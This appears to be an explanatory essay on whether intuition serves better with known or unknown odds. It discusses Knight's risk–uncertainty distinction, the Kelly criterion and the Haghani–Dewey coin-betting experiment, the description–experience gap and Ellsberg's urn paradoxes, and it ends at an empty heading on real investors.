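# Risk, Ambiguity and Intuition: Judging Investment Returns and Noises in the Forest

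## Risk, ambiguity and intuition: what the question asks

Psychologists, economists and biologists have long studied how well quick, unreasoned judgement serves people who must decide before they know what will happen. A common claim is that the answer depends on the kind of decision, and that human intuition is inadequate for judging investment returns but adaptive for judging noises in the forest. On this view, a saver judging what a share fund will return over the next ten years should distrust gut feeling, while a walker who hears a noise in the forest and runs before thinking has acted sensibly.

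Andrew Lo, a finance professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in the Nautilus interview *To Become a Better Investor, Think Like Darwin* (2017) that the fight-or-flight response helps a person under attack in a back alley but helps much less in a financial crash, because financial markets are too recent for human evolution to have caught up with them. A PBS column went further: "We seem designed to lose money in financial markets." According to the column, a herding instinct led people to buy houses in 2007 and gold in 2011, and to sell shares in 2009, when the Dow Jones index of large US companies was below 6,600.

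People who make the claim usually argue that investment returns involve measurable risk, which calls for arithmetic, while threats are ambiguous and come without numbers. They add that the mental shortcuts humans inherited evolved for threats. Whether this explanation holds depends a good deal on the meanings of "risk", "ambiguous", "intuition" and "adaptive", which writers use loosely.

### Known odds, unknown odds and incomplete lists

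The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, described three ways of arriving at a probability. For a perfect die, calculation is enough. The die has six equal faces, so the chance of a six is one in six, and Knight thought it would be ridiculous to throw it a few hundred thousand times to find out. The chance of a house fire can't be calculated this way, but an insurer can count how many buildings burned in past years. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can use neither method, because the decision is too unusual to compare with a large group of similar ones. The manufacturer works through some figures and forms what Knight called an estimate.

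Knight called the die and the fires "risk" and the factory "uncertainty". The test is whether anyone knows how the outcomes are distributed over a group of cases. If someone does, grouping the cases removes the unpredictability. A champagne producer cannot tell which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant share do, so the producer adds the loss to the price, like the cost of labour.

Risk still has roughly this meaning: a situation in which the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known. Knight's "uncertainty" is too broad to be useful here because it covers both people who lack only the probabilities and people who also lack the list of outcomes. Ambiguity is the milder condition, in which the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not. The statistician Leonard Savage (1972) gives an example in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. Five good eggs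 are in a bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, lies unbroken beside it. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The cook knows the six possible consequences, which range from a six-egg omelette to five ruined eggs, but not the probability that the egg is rotten.

Savage used the term "small world" for a decision that someone can survey completely in this way. The cook can enlarge it if necessary. If the cook is unsure whether one rotten egg really spoils an omelette, that question can be added to the table, which then has four possible states of the world instead of two. But a decision can only be enlarged so far. Someone who took the proverb "look before you leap" literally would have to choose a single plan for the rest of life, covering everything that might happen. Savage called that "utterly ridiculous" and added that people cannot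 even plan a picnic on the principle. A picnic is a large world, a situation in which even the list of possible outcomes or options is incomplete, because anyone who writes the list will miss something, such as wasps or a closed road.

These categories are not tidy, partly because one person can know the odds when another doesn't. Knight imagined two people in front of an urn of red and black balls. One knows only the colours, while the other knows that there are three red balls to every black one. Drawing from the urn involves ambiguity for the first person and risk for the second.

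One school of thought more or less does away with ambiguity. If the cook is willing to bet on the egg at some odds, and bets consistently, then the cook acts as though the egg had a definite probability of being rotten. Savage put this idea into mathematical form, and Zappia (2022), in *On measurable uncertainty and the fight for taking uncertainty seriously in economics*, traces how it became standard among economists in the 1950s and allowed them to treat uncertainty as if it were risk. Knight had already seen that business people attach fractions to their hunches, but he insisted that such a fraction has only the form of a probability, with no group of cases behind it. Knight's usage is more helpful for asking whether intuition copes better with known or unknown odds, since otherwise everybody with an opinion would count as knowing the odds.

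The forum post *Risk and uncertainty* argues that the distinction relies on vague phrases such as "known" probabilities, and that its defenders treat a difference of degree as absolute. This seems largely right, and Knight conceded much of it. He described all gradations between a uniform group of fire hazards and a unique act of judgement. Risk and ambiguity are best thought of as the ends of a scale, with most real decisions somewhere along it.

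### Intuition and heuristics

An intuition is a judgement that comes to mind quickly, without deliberate steps or awareness of the cues behind it. Knight compared the process to recalling a forgotten name. The mind rambles for a while, then the answer appears, and the person can say almost nothing about how it arrived. A heuristic is a simple rule that ignores part of the information. Although the two terms often appear together, "intuition" refers to how a judgement comes about and "heuristic" to the rule it follows.

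Mousavi and Gigerenzer (2014) state in *Risk, uncertainty, and heuristics* that people can follow any heuristic consciously or unconsciously, and that only the unconscious use is intuition. One of their examples is the gaze heuristic, which baseball players and dogs both use to catch something in flight, though a dog could not state the rule.

An investor who uses the 1/N rule divides money equally among the N investments on offer. With $12,000 and four funds, each fund gets $3,000. The rule is a heuristic because it ignores all information about the funds, including their past returns. But using it need not involve intuition, since the investor may have chosen it after a month of reading statistical studies and may apply it with a calculator. Gigerenzer argues more broadly that simple rules can beat complex calculation when nobody knows the odds. If 1/N supports that thesis, this would be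 evidence in favor of a heuristic, but it would not show whether anyone should trust a gut feeling about a share. Similarly, an investor who loses money on hunches has not discredited simple rules.

Even careful calculation relies on intuition. Before calculating, a person has to reduce the large world to a small one, for example by choosing which acts to list and which possibilities to leave out. Savage could find no general rule for this and thought it might be a matter of judgement and experience.

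### Being right and coming out ahead

The standard way to value a gamble with known odds is its expected value: multiply each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose a fairground stall charges $3 for one throw of a fair die and pays $12 for a six. A player who throws a six is $9 better off, and a player who throws anything else has lost $3. The expected value of a throw is

(1/6 × $9) + (5/6 × −$3) = $1.50 − $2.50 = −$1.00

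so someone who plays all afternoon will lose about a dollar a throw. Now let the stall raise the prize to $24. A six is then worth $21 after the fee, and the expected value becomes $3.50 − $2.50, a gain of one dollar a throw. Anyone who can afford a run of losses should now back the six every time, even though the forecast "this will be a six" is still wrong on five throws out of six. A person who cared only about being right would forecast "no six" every time and keep the $3.

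Accuracy and payoff are therefore separate standards, and each half of the claim uses a different one. People who call intuition inadequate for judging returns usually mean that its estimates are inaccurate, for example that an investor expects 12 per cent a year and gets 5. A trait is adaptive if it tends to raise survival and reproduction in a given environment, whether or not the beliefs involved are accurate. The science writer Michael Shermer (2009) gives the example of somebody who hears a rustle in the grass and mistakes the wind for a dangerous predator. That person is wrong, but is also more likely to survive.

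This makes the comparison lopsided. A walker who flees from every rustle will look like a terrible judge of noises if both are judged on accuracy. If both are judged on payoff, some poor forecasts about returns may be harmless, since a saver with a wildly wrong idea of what a fund will earn might still hold it for thirty years and do well. Intuition may do worse with investments by either standard, but testing investors on accuracy and walkers on survival can't establish that.

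Investing and natural selection can both be judged by payoff, but the payoff is money in investing and descendants in natural selection. According to researchers whose work appears in Stanford News' *Stanford scholar suggests how evolution wired us for “irrational” decisions*, people do not pursue descendants directly. Hunger and love for their children motivate them from day to day, and these promote reproduction in the long run. How much pessimism is best for survival depends on the surroundings. Hunters who pursue rare, big game may bring home more calories, but their households can go hungry when they fail.

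The consequences of a mistake also differ between the two settings. The financial journalist Jason Zweig, in *Is Your Brain Wired for Wealth?*, warns that an investor who panics at a false alarm and sells everything can lose as much as one who ignores a real danger, partly because the seller misses the recovery. A walker who mistakes the wind for a threat and runs only gets a little out of breath. That difference alone might make the same jumpiness useful in the forest but lose people money in the market, even if they judged both situations equally well, and whether or not they knew the odds in either.

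Besides accuracy and payoff, decision theorists often apply a third standard, consistency. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, the economist Ken Binmore (2017) points out that Savage's theory contains no test of accuracy. His example is Alice, a roulette player who feels lucky. Her bets may be consistent with one another and still imply probabilities unrelated to the wheel's actual odds.

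### Are returns risk, and are noises ambiguity?

The usual explanation of the claim depends on a premise that its supporters rarely state, that returns belong under risk and noises under ambiguity. The premise has some appeal, because the walker in the forest has no table of any kind, whereas stock markets have left long records that an investor can tabulate much as an insurer tabulates fires. Lo, for instance, puts the average volatility of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, at about 16 per cent over a long history.

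Knight, however, attributed the entrepreneur's profit to uncertainty that no one can measure. Every competitor can work out the cost of a measurable risk, such as champagne bottles bursting, and include it in the price, so nobody earns a profit by bearing it. Knight was writing about profits, not the returns on a share fund. But a share is a claim on a company's profits, so shareholders must bear at least some of the same uncertainty.

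Later writers describe investment in similar terms. Binmore thinks it clear that Savage would have regarded finance as a large world, and cites the credit crunch of 2007–2008 as a spectacular example of an event whose implications people had not worked through beforehand. *How Ambiguity Aversion Affects Investment Choices*, a Knowledge at Wharton article about research on how investors react to unknown odds, says that households often make decisions about saving, investment and insurance without knowing the probabilities precisely. Long records help only as far as the future resembles the past, and Lo's own theory of markets starts from the observation that the environment keeps changing.

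The other half of the premise is also doubtful, because a noise in the forest can be modelled as a case of risk. Scientific American reported on a model by the biologists Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko of when natural selection will favour belief in a pattern that may be false. The condition is pb > c, where p is a probability, b is the benefit of holding the belief if it is true, and c is the cost of holding it. When the model is applied to a rustle in the grass, p is a definite number, like the one-in-six chance at the fairground stall.

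A defender of the premise can correctly reply that the animal in the grass does not know p, as in the example of the two people and the urn. But a huge number of rustles have occurred over many generations, and selection can fit behaviour to their frequency without any animal knowing it. If the test is whether the cases form a group, rustles look more like house fires than like the enlargement of a factory.

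The group may be of little comfort to one walker on one evening. Knight thought a sensible person would hardly ever treat a decision as completely isolated, because gains and losses even out over a lifetime of similar decisions. His only exception was a decision that puts a person's whole fortune, or life, at stake. That exception covers both a walker who may be about to meet a predator and a saver who has put everything into one company.

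## A coin with stated odds: intuition when the risk is known

Nobody knows the true chance that a share will rise, so an investor who loses money can blame the odds. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a coin, and told them in bold type that it would land heads 60 per cent of the time. This game involves risk but no ambiguity, so any failure has to come from how the players used the odds.

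The players bet on a simulated coin on their laptops. On each flip a player could stake any part of the balance on heads or tails, and won or lost the amount staked. They had half an hour, enough time for about 300 flips. Haghani and Dewey promised to pay out the final balance up to a maximum. The maximum was $250, but they revealed the amount only to players who placed a bet that could reach it. Most of the players studied economics or finance or had recently started work in finance, and 14 worked for two leading asset managers.

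Betting on this coin resembles owning shares, because the odds are moderately favourable and each result changes the sum available for the next bet. Haghani and Dewey compare the two by dividing the average return of each by the standard deviation of its returns, a measure of how widely they vary. The ratio is about 0.2 for the coin and was about 0.33 for US shares over the previous fifty years.

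In their simulations, a player who staked a constant 10, 15 or 20 per cent of the balance on heads reached the cap 95 per cent of the time. Only 21 per cent of the real players reached it, and 28 per cent went bust. The average payout was $91.

Some of the mistakes were crude. Forty-one players bet on tails, 29 of them more than five times, although a bet of any size on tails loses money on average. Curiosity might explain one or two such bets. Distrust of the stated odds might explain more, but three-quarters of the players who answered a question about it afterwards said they believed the coin favoured heads. The 13 players who bet on tails most often were also more likely to do so just after a run of heads. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely even though the flips are independent.

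### How much to stake

Deciding how much to bet is harder than choosing heads, and expected value is a poor guide to the right amount. Staking the whole balance on heads gains 20 per cent on average, more than any smaller stake, so a player who cared only about the average would do it on every flip. After ten flips, that player would have a 0.6 per cent chance of having any money left. The average is high only because the rare survivor would hold $25,600 in a game without a cap.

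To see what happens to a more typical player, suppose someone always stakes a fraction f of the balance on heads. A win multiplies the balance by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After n flips, h of them heads, the $25 has become

25 × (1 + f)^h × (1 − f)^(n − h)

In a long game about 60 per cent of the flips land heads. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and dividing by the number of flips gives the average growth per flip:

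g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

Growth peaks where the slope of this curve is zero, which means 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), or f = 0.2. At that stake g is 0.0201, so the balance grows by about 2 per cent a flip. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published the general rule in the 1950s. For an even-money bet that wins with probability p, the Kelly criterion is to stake a fraction 2p − 1 of the balance. According to *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023), a bettor who follows the rule over repeated bets will, with probability one, end up richer than every other bettor.

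The table below compares four stakes. The last column gives the balance after ten flips that land six heads and four tails, in any order.

| Share of balance staked on heads | Expected gain per flip | Long-run growth per flip | $25 after six heads and four tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% | $29.06 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% | $30.58 |
| 50% | 10% | −3.3% | $17.80 |
| 100% | 20% | ruin | $0 |

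A player who stakes half the balance on heads each time loses money even when heads comes up six times in ten, exactly as the favourable odds predict. A 50 per cent gain followed by a 50 per cent loss turns $100 into $75, and six wins in ten are too few to make up for that. Any stake above about 39 per cent of the balance shrinks it in the long run. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) makes the general point that when gains and losses multiply, fluctuations reduce long-run growth even if they leave the expected value unchanged.

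Even at the best stake, the average result is far higher than the typical one. Haghani and Dewey calculate that players who bet 20 per cent of their money on each of 300 flips, with no cap, would end with $3.2 million on average, while the median player would have $10,504. The average is so much higher because a few players would win enormous sums.

### Were the players really wrong?

The Kelly criterion assumes that the balance is all the money the player has. But $25 is a small part of most people's money, and *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy* (Viswanathan, 2016) showed that some of the large bets could therefore be rational. In its example, a player has 25 flips and outside savings worth 1,000 times the game balance. If this player values money the way the Kelly criterion assumes, the best opening bet is about 66 per cent of the balance, and the best bet near the end of the game is the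 whole balance.

This defence works less well for the game people actually played, which had a cap and lasted much longer. *The Kelly Coin-Flipping Game*, an online analysis, solves the capped game for a player who wants the highest average payout regardless of risk. With three flips left, such a player should indeed stake the whole $25. With 150 flips left, the best opening bet is only $3 or $4, because going bust would forfeit so many good bets. Perfect play over 300 flips earns $246.61 on average, and the real players earned about 37 per cent of that. The solution assumes that the player knows the size of the cap, whereas Haghani and Dewey's players knew only that there was one. But nobody could have expected a very large payout from two researchers handing out $25 stakes, and no amount of outside wealth justifies a bet on tails.

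The average bet was 15 per cent of the balance. Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, describe this as relatively close to the optimal 20 per cent, though they note that bets varied a lot within and between players. This variation was the main problem. Someone who stakes 5 per cent nine times and then everything once has an average stake of 14.5 per cent, but a 40 per cent chance of ruin on the last flip even when betting on heads. Eighteen of the 61 players staked everything on a single flip at some point.

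It is less clear that intuition was to blame. In interviews after the game, quite a few players said they thought it best to raise the stake after a loss, and others had kept to small, fixed bets to try to avoid ruin. These are heuristics, and people who can explain their rule afterwards may well have followed it deliberately. The experiment is better evidence about untrained judgement in general than about gut feeling. Only five players had heard of the Kelly criterion, and two of them did poorly.

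### Why multiplication is hard to judge

Even players who never bet on tails could go wrong by adding percentage gains and losses instead of compounding them. Ensthaler, Nottmeyer and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden skewness*, asked people about an asset that starts at 10,000 and, in each of twelve periods, either rises by 70 per cent or falls by 60 per cent with equal probability. Participants chose one of five ranges for its final value and won €20 if a simulation ended in that range. The most popular choice, with 43 per cent of answers, was 12,800 to 19,200. Only 6 per cent chose the lowest range, up to 6,400, although the asset ends there 80 per cent of the time.

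The popular answer matches the result of adding the percentage changes. A 70% rise and a 60% fall average to a gain of 5% per period, and adding twelve such gains turns 10,000 into 16,000, the exact middle of the popular range. But one rise and one fall multiply the value by 1.7 × 0.4 = 0.68, so six such pairs leave 989, the median result. A coin player who stakes half the balance on each flip and makes the same error would expect six heads and four tails to turn $25 into $50, when the true figure is $17.80.

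Participants in these experiments had time to think, so their choices could reflect bad calculation rather than intuition. Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, tried to separate intuition from deliberation. They gave 81 people 80 choices between pairs of bets with stated outcomes, and put some of them under mild time pressure with a running clock. When results multiplied the player's capital, the two bets in a pair had the same expected value, but the safer one always gave faster long-run growth. People with the clock chose the safer bet more often, so the more intuitive group came closer to maximising growth. When results were added to the capital instead, the clock made no difference.

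This result counts against the view that stated odds always call for slow calculation, but the evidence is fairly weak. The respondents had formal training in expected values, which may have misled the slower group. The prizes also went to the six people who finished with the most capital, which can reward taking extra risk, so some of the slower group may have been responding sensibly to the prizes.

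Skjold and colleagues provide stronger evidence that quick choices can suit multiplicative growth. They recruited people in Copenhagen with no training in finance or mathematics and let them watch images change a balance. Each image multiplied the balance by a fixed factor, such as 1.184 or 0.649, in one session and added or subtracted a fixed number of points in another. After 135 changes per session, participants made 160 choices between 50–50 gambles built from the images, with 2.2 seconds for each choice. A person who wants the fastest growth should avoid volatile gambles when results multiply and ignore volatility when they add. The 58 participants in the analysis adjusted in this way, and a model based on maximising growth explained their choices better than one in which each person has a fixed attitude to risk.

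People with no quantitative training handled multiplication well after watching it happen, whereas finance students who had read the odds of a coin often went bust. The two experiments differ in more than presentation, because Skjold's participants chose between ready-made gambles and never had to decide how much to stake. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the coin players would have done better if they had learned by watching.

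### Reading the odds and living with them

Other researchers have given people the same gamble in both forms. In a decision from description, people read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. In a decision from experience, they typically see two unlabelled buttons on a screen and learn what each one pays by pressing it. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, contrast an investor, who can read a fund brochure, with a person about to cross a busy street, who has only experience to go on.

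People who read the odds choose differently from people who learn them from experience, a result known as the description–experience gap. According to Hertwig and Erev (2009), in *The description–experience gap in risky choice*, people who read the odds tend to act as if rare events mattered more than their probabilities warrant, while people who learn from experience tend to act as if they mattered less. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, illustrate the gap with an experiment from 2004. One option paid 3 for certain, and the other paid 4 with a probability of 80 per cent and otherwise nothing. Of the people who read this description, 36 per cent chose the gamble, compared with 88 per cent of those who learned by pressing buttons.

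Wulff and colleagues also pooled more than 70,000 choices from many such studies. The gap averaged 9.7 percentage points, but it rose to about 20 when one option was certain and almost disappeared when both were risky. Its largest cause was that people stopped sampling too soon. They typically pressed the buttons about 20 times in total, and in 36 per cent of cases they missed at least one possible outcome. Someone who tries an option seven times has a 48 per cent chance of missing an outcome that occurs one time in ten. But small samples cannot explain the whole gap, because a gap remained when experimenters made sure that the outcomes people saw matched the true odds.

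The gap probably explains little of what went wrong with the coin. Tails was not rare, coming up about 40 per cent of the time, and the players had both a description of the odds and plenty of experience with the coin. Haghani and Dewey saw no sign that the players' betting improved during the half hour. The players seem to have struggled mostly with choosing how much to bet, which few people have learned to do.

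For shares the gap could matter more, because crashes are rare. Lejarraga, Woike and Hertwig (2016), in *Description and experience*, gave 200 people an imaginary €100 to divide each month between a cash account and a fund that followed the Spanish share index. The returns were real but shown under false dates. They came from July 1999 to September 2013, when the index crashed twice, by 57 and 52 per cent. Participants' pay depended on their results. Some participants invested from the beginning, and others joined in month 40, after most of the first crash. The rest joined in month 100, after seeing a graph of past prices that either included the first crash or left it out.

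Lejarraga and colleagues compared everyone from month 100 onwards. People who had already been investing kept 24.6 per cent of their money in shares, against 37.6 per cent for those who had seen a graph. Including the crash in the graph made almost no difference. People who had invested through the crash held 22.4 per cent in shares, against 26.9 per cent for those who joined later, but that difference could be due to chance.

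In a second experiment, the researchers turned the price chart upside down, so that the crashes became booms. The experienced investors again held less in shares than the graph readers, 20.4 against 28.3 per cent. This time the early experience had a clearer effect. People who had invested through the first boom held 24.8 per cent in shares, and those who had missed it held 16.2 per cent. A third experiment repeated the first but matched the groups' starting wealth, to check whether the experienced investors were cautious only because they had lost money. The gap shrank, with the experienced investors holding 25 per cent in shares and the graph readers 30.2 per cent.

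One possible explanation is that someone who checks an investment every month sees many small losses, while a graph reader takes in the whole period at once. Lejarraga and colleagues favour this explanation, and in their statistical model the gap comes from a stronger dislike of risk among the investors who learned from experience. They also cite a 2013 study by Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley in which experience had the opposite effect. People who watched simulated returns took more risk than people who read about them, and perceived the risk more accurately. Those simulations had no effect on the participants' own wealth, which may be why watching them did not make people cautious.

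This doesn't show which group of investors judged better. Month 100 was October 2007, just before the second crash, so holding fewer shares happened to be a good idea. In a long rising market, the same caution would have cost them a lot in missed gains.

Participants tended to put more into shares after prices rose and less after prices fell, whether they had learned from a graph or from experience. In the first experiment, 91 per cent of them did this. The coin players who kept betting on tails made the opposite mistake by expecting a run of heads to end.

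## Ellsberg's urns: known odds against unknown odds

Haghani and Dewey told their players exactly how favourable the coin was. People make most decisions without that information. One way to find out how much they mind is to offer them known and unknown odds side by side, as the economist Daniel Ellsberg did with two imaginary urns in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The other also holds 100 red and black balls, but the player doesn't know how many of each. Drawing a ball of the right colour wins $100.

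With either urn, most people do not care which colour they bet on. But when Ellsberg asked people which urn they preferred for a bet on red, most chose the 50–50 urn, and they chose it again for black. A small minority preferred the urn with unknown odds both times.

The majority avoid the mystery urn whether they are betting on red or on black, which makes it hard to say what they believe about its contents. If they avoid it for red because they think a red ball is less than 50 per cent likely, they must think a black ball is more than 50 per cent likely, and they should prefer that urn for a bet on black. Their choices show ambiguity aversion, a preference for bets with known probabilities over comparable bets with unknown ones. Knight, by contrast, thought that someone who knew only the colours in an urn would have to bet as though the chances were equal, and such a person would have no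 reason to prefer either urn.

Ellsberg gathered his answers informally, several of them from well-known economists and statisticians, but he also cites an almost identical experiment by John Chipman that had similar results. When Ellsberg asked people to suppose that they had already drawn one red and one black ball from the mystery urn, or two of each, they became less reluctant to use it. But they would still pay much less for a draw from it than for a draw from the 50–50 urn.

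### The three-colour urn

Ellsberg's other problem uses a single urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The player draws one ball and wins either $100 or nothing. Ellsberg first asks whether the player would rather bet on red or on black. He then asks whether they would rather bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow". People most often choose red in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second.

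Each choice looks sensible by itself, because in both cases people take the bet whose odds they know. In the first, exactly 30 balls are red, while anywhere from 0 to 60 are black. In the second, exactly 60 are black or yellow, while anywhere from 30 to 90 are red or yellow.

No single set of probabilities fits both choices, however. Let r, b and y be the probabilities that a player attaches to red, black and yellow, and let $100 be worth 1 to the player and nothing be worth 0. The expected value of a bet is then the total probability of the colours that pay. A player who prefers red to black must have

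r > b

and a player who prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" must have

b + y > r + y

Subtracting y from both sides leaves b > r, which contradicts r > b.

The proof does not depend on the number of red balls or the size of the prize. Dislike of risk cannot explain the choices, because every bet has the same two outcomes and the contradiction arises for any player who prefers $100 to nothing. A player who thought black and yellow equally likely would be indifferent in both questions.

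Subtracting y corresponds to the sure-thing principle in Savage's theory. If the ball is yellow, "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" both pay $100, so the choice makes no difference. If the ball is not yellow, the player is back to choosing between red and black. Savage concluded that someone who prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", and he knew of almost no other principle of decision that people accept so readily. Yet Savage himself violated the principle when Ellsberg tested him, and stood by his choices after thinking them over.

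Ambiguity aversion can persist after careful thought. Ellsberg told his readers to take their time, and a number of people kept to their choices after studying the axioms they had broken. Others, such as the economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson, followed the axioms from the start. The statistician Howard Raiffa tended to break them by intuition, felt guilty and went back to analyse the problem.

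### Judging each bet by its worst case

The best-known rule that produces the usual choices is maxmin expected utility (the maxmin rule). Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the rule its standard mathematical form in 1989. A player who follows the rule considers every set of probabilities that the evidence allows, works out what each bet is worth under the set least favourable to that bet, and picks the bet with the highest result. In the three-colour urn, the evidence allows any number of black balls from 0 to 60.

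| Bet pays $100 on | Fewest winning balls | Most winning balls | Expected value in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 30 | $33.33 |
| Black | 0 | 60 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | 30 | 90 | $33.33 |
| Black or yellow | 60 | 60 | $66.67 |

A maxmin player chooses red over black, because $33.33 is more than $0, and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", because $66.67 is more than $33.33. These choices depend on judging the bets by two different urns. The worst urn for black has no black balls, and the worst urn for "red or yellow" has no yellow ones. No single urn can lack both, since 60 of the balls are black or yellow.

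The rule is also extremely cautious. Suppose the prize for black rose to $1 million while the prize for red stayed at $100. A maxmin player would still bet on red, because the urn might contain no black balls.

Ellsberg objected that looking only at the worst case ignores whatever evidence the player does have. He proposed a compromise in which the player makes a best estimate of the probabilities and then values each bet at

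c × (expected value on the best estimate) + (1 − c) × (expected value in the worst case)

where c is the player's confidence in the estimate, from 0 to 1. With c at one quarter and a best estimate of 30 black and 30 yellow balls, the bet on black is worth 1/4 × $33.33 + 3/4 × $0 = $8.33, and red is still worth $33.33. "Red or yellow" is worth $41.67, against $66.67 for "black or yellow". The player makes the usual choices but would switch to black for a prize of $1 million.

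Confidence also determines how much a player will give up to avoid ambiguity. Ellsberg reports that many people still prefer red after he removes one red ball, though everybody switches eventually as he removes more. Under his formula, a player with c at three quarters would switch to black once the urn held only 22 red balls.

### Is the preference a mistake?

*The Savage theorem and the Ellsberg paradox*, a post on the LessWrong forum, reports that almost everyone there sides with Savage against the usual choices.

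Ellsberg himself states their complaint well. A player's best estimate already allows for the chance that the urn contains few black balls, so giving the worst case extra weight counts it twice. Ellsberg's cautious player replies that the estimate rests on almost nothing. It would be good enough for a bet of a few pennies, but if the stakes were high, the player would also want to know how bad things could be if it were wrong. This is a reasonable answer for someone about to invest their savings, but it is less convincing for the urn, where a player who chooses badly loses nothing and just has a smaller chance of winning $100.

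Even people who think some probabilities are unknowable have doubts about the maxmin rule, which picks the option with the best worst case. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* defends Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty against the standard view in economics, but warns regulators that the rule, though tempting, has serious problems.

Nate Soares, who writes on LessWrong as So8res, argues that anyone who has to act must eventually turn their doubts into a single probability, even if that feels uncomfortable. Critics who agree can add that risk and ambiguity are the ends of a scale, and that people can often put useful numbers on events that seem to have no odds. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied forecasts of hundreds of events that clever people had called too unusual for probabilities, such as Greece leaving the eurozone. The best forecasters were fairly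 well calibrated, meaning that events they called 70 per cent likely happened about 70 per cent of the time.

Neither point weakens Ellsberg's argument much. His measure of confidence is a matter of degree, and a player can be slightly averse to slightly doubtful odds. A forecaster may also have a sensible probability for Greece leaving the eurozone and still trust it less than the one-in-six chance of rolling a particular number on a die.

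### What the aversion can cost

Critics have a stronger case if they can show that ambiguity aversion costs people money. Ellsberg saw no obvious reason why a cautious player should do worse in the long run. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue that such players are vulnerable to a money pump, a series of choices in which someone gives up, for no gain, what they could have kept for free. Their argument holds under general conditions and applies to people who seek ambiguity as well as those who avoid it. It also improves on older arguments, which assumed that rational people expect to choose rationally even after choosing irrationally.

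So8res describes a simpler way to miss out. The chance that a coin lands heads is somewhere between 40 and 60 per cent. One bet wins 60 cents on heads and loses 50 cents on tails, and another does the reverse. At even odds each bet is worth 5 cents on average. But a maxmin player judges the bet on heads as though heads had a 40 per cent chance, which gives

0.4 × 60 − 0.6 × 50 = −6 cents

and turns it down. The player turns down the bet on tails too, by assuming a 60 per cent chance of heads. Yet anyone who takes both bets gains 10 cents however the coin lands.

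A friend of So8res who defends the maxmin rule answers that he would gladly accept both bets together. This works if someone offers him both at once, but So8res points out that in life many opportunities pass before a balancing one comes along.

*The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps*, the sequel to the LessWrong post about Savage's theorem, claims to have found a method that produces Ellsberg's choices and still resists money pumps. If that is right, the method must violate one of Elga and Gustafsson's general conditions. In any case, a money pump needs somebody to offer the right choices in the right order, and few people ever meet such a person. Money-pump arguments are better at showing that ambiguity-averse preferences are inconsistent than at predicting how much money people will lose.

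A more ordinary cost comes from accepting worse odds just to know what they are. Many of Ellsberg's respondents still preferred to bet on red from the known urn when it held only 49 red balls out of 100. If the mystery urn is as likely to favour red as black, that preference costs them a dollar on average.

### A better-informed opponent

Some of what looks like ambiguity aversion may be sensible suspicion of whoever is offering the bet. So8res imagines a tennis match between Anabel and Zara in which one player is far better, but the bettor doesn't know which. If a bookmaker offers even odds on Zara, the bettor should suspect that the bookmaker knows Zara will lose. Refusing this bet requires no special rule for ambiguity, because the offer is itself a reason to lower one's estimate of Zara's chances. So8res concedes that avoiding unclear bets could be a good heuristic in a world where people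 mostly offer bets they expect to win, but still calls ambiguity aversion in humans a bias. In a later post, *Knightian uncertainty*, So8res compares the maxmin rule to the outlook of Paranoid Perry, an imaginary man who assumes that ambiguity will work against him, and rejects both.

Suspicion explains the usual choices in the three-colour problem better when the two questions are about separate urns, as in So8res's version, than when they are about the same urn, as in Ellsberg's. With two urns, a hostile organiser could leave the black balls out of one and the yellow balls out of the other, and a player who feared this would be right to make the usual choices. With one urn, an organiser who leaves out the black balls has to put in 60 yellow ones, which makes "red or yellow" certain to win. A player who feared that trick should choose red and then "red or yellow", but most people do not.

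Ellsberg had also considered rigged urns. He noticed that people were usually indifferent between betting on black and betting on yellow, so any suspicions must have roughly cancelled out. Suspicion makes more sense in the stock market, where the person selling a share may know more about the company than the buyer.

### Comparative ignorance

All of Ellsberg's questions put a clear bet next to a vague one. In 1995, Craig Fox and Amos Tversky proposed that this comparison causes people's aversion to the vague bet, an explanation they called the comparative ignorance hypothesis. In their studies, people who valued both bets together showed the usual aversion, but it seemed to disappear when each person saw only one of the bets. They thought people could also become averse by comparing themselves with someone who knows more. *Ambiguity in Individual Choice and Market Environments* extended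 the test from individual choices to market outcomes and found support for the hypothesis.

Earlier work by Chip Heath and Tversky had shown that people do not always avoid unknown odds. They prefer betting on their own vague beliefs to betting on a game of chance when they feel knowledgeable about the subject, but not otherwise, when they prefer the game of chance. A keen football fan might rather bet on a match than on an urn that seems to offer the same chance of winning, even though nobody can state the match's exact odds.

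Arló-Costa and Helzner (2010), in *Ambiguity aversion*, describe Fox and Tversky's explanation as an indirect defence of Savage, because it attributes the choices in the two-urn problem to a psychological effect. They use their own experiment to challenge its application to the three-colour urn. The explanation is hard to apply there because even a player offered only the bet on black knows that exactly a third of the balls are red.

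If Fox and Tversky are right, a share fund could put off a saver who sees it next to a fixed-rate savings account but appeal to one who considers it alone. A walker who hears a noise in the forest rarely has a noise with known odds to compare it with, so this aversion to unknown odds may hardly arise there.

### Ambiguity aversion among real investors

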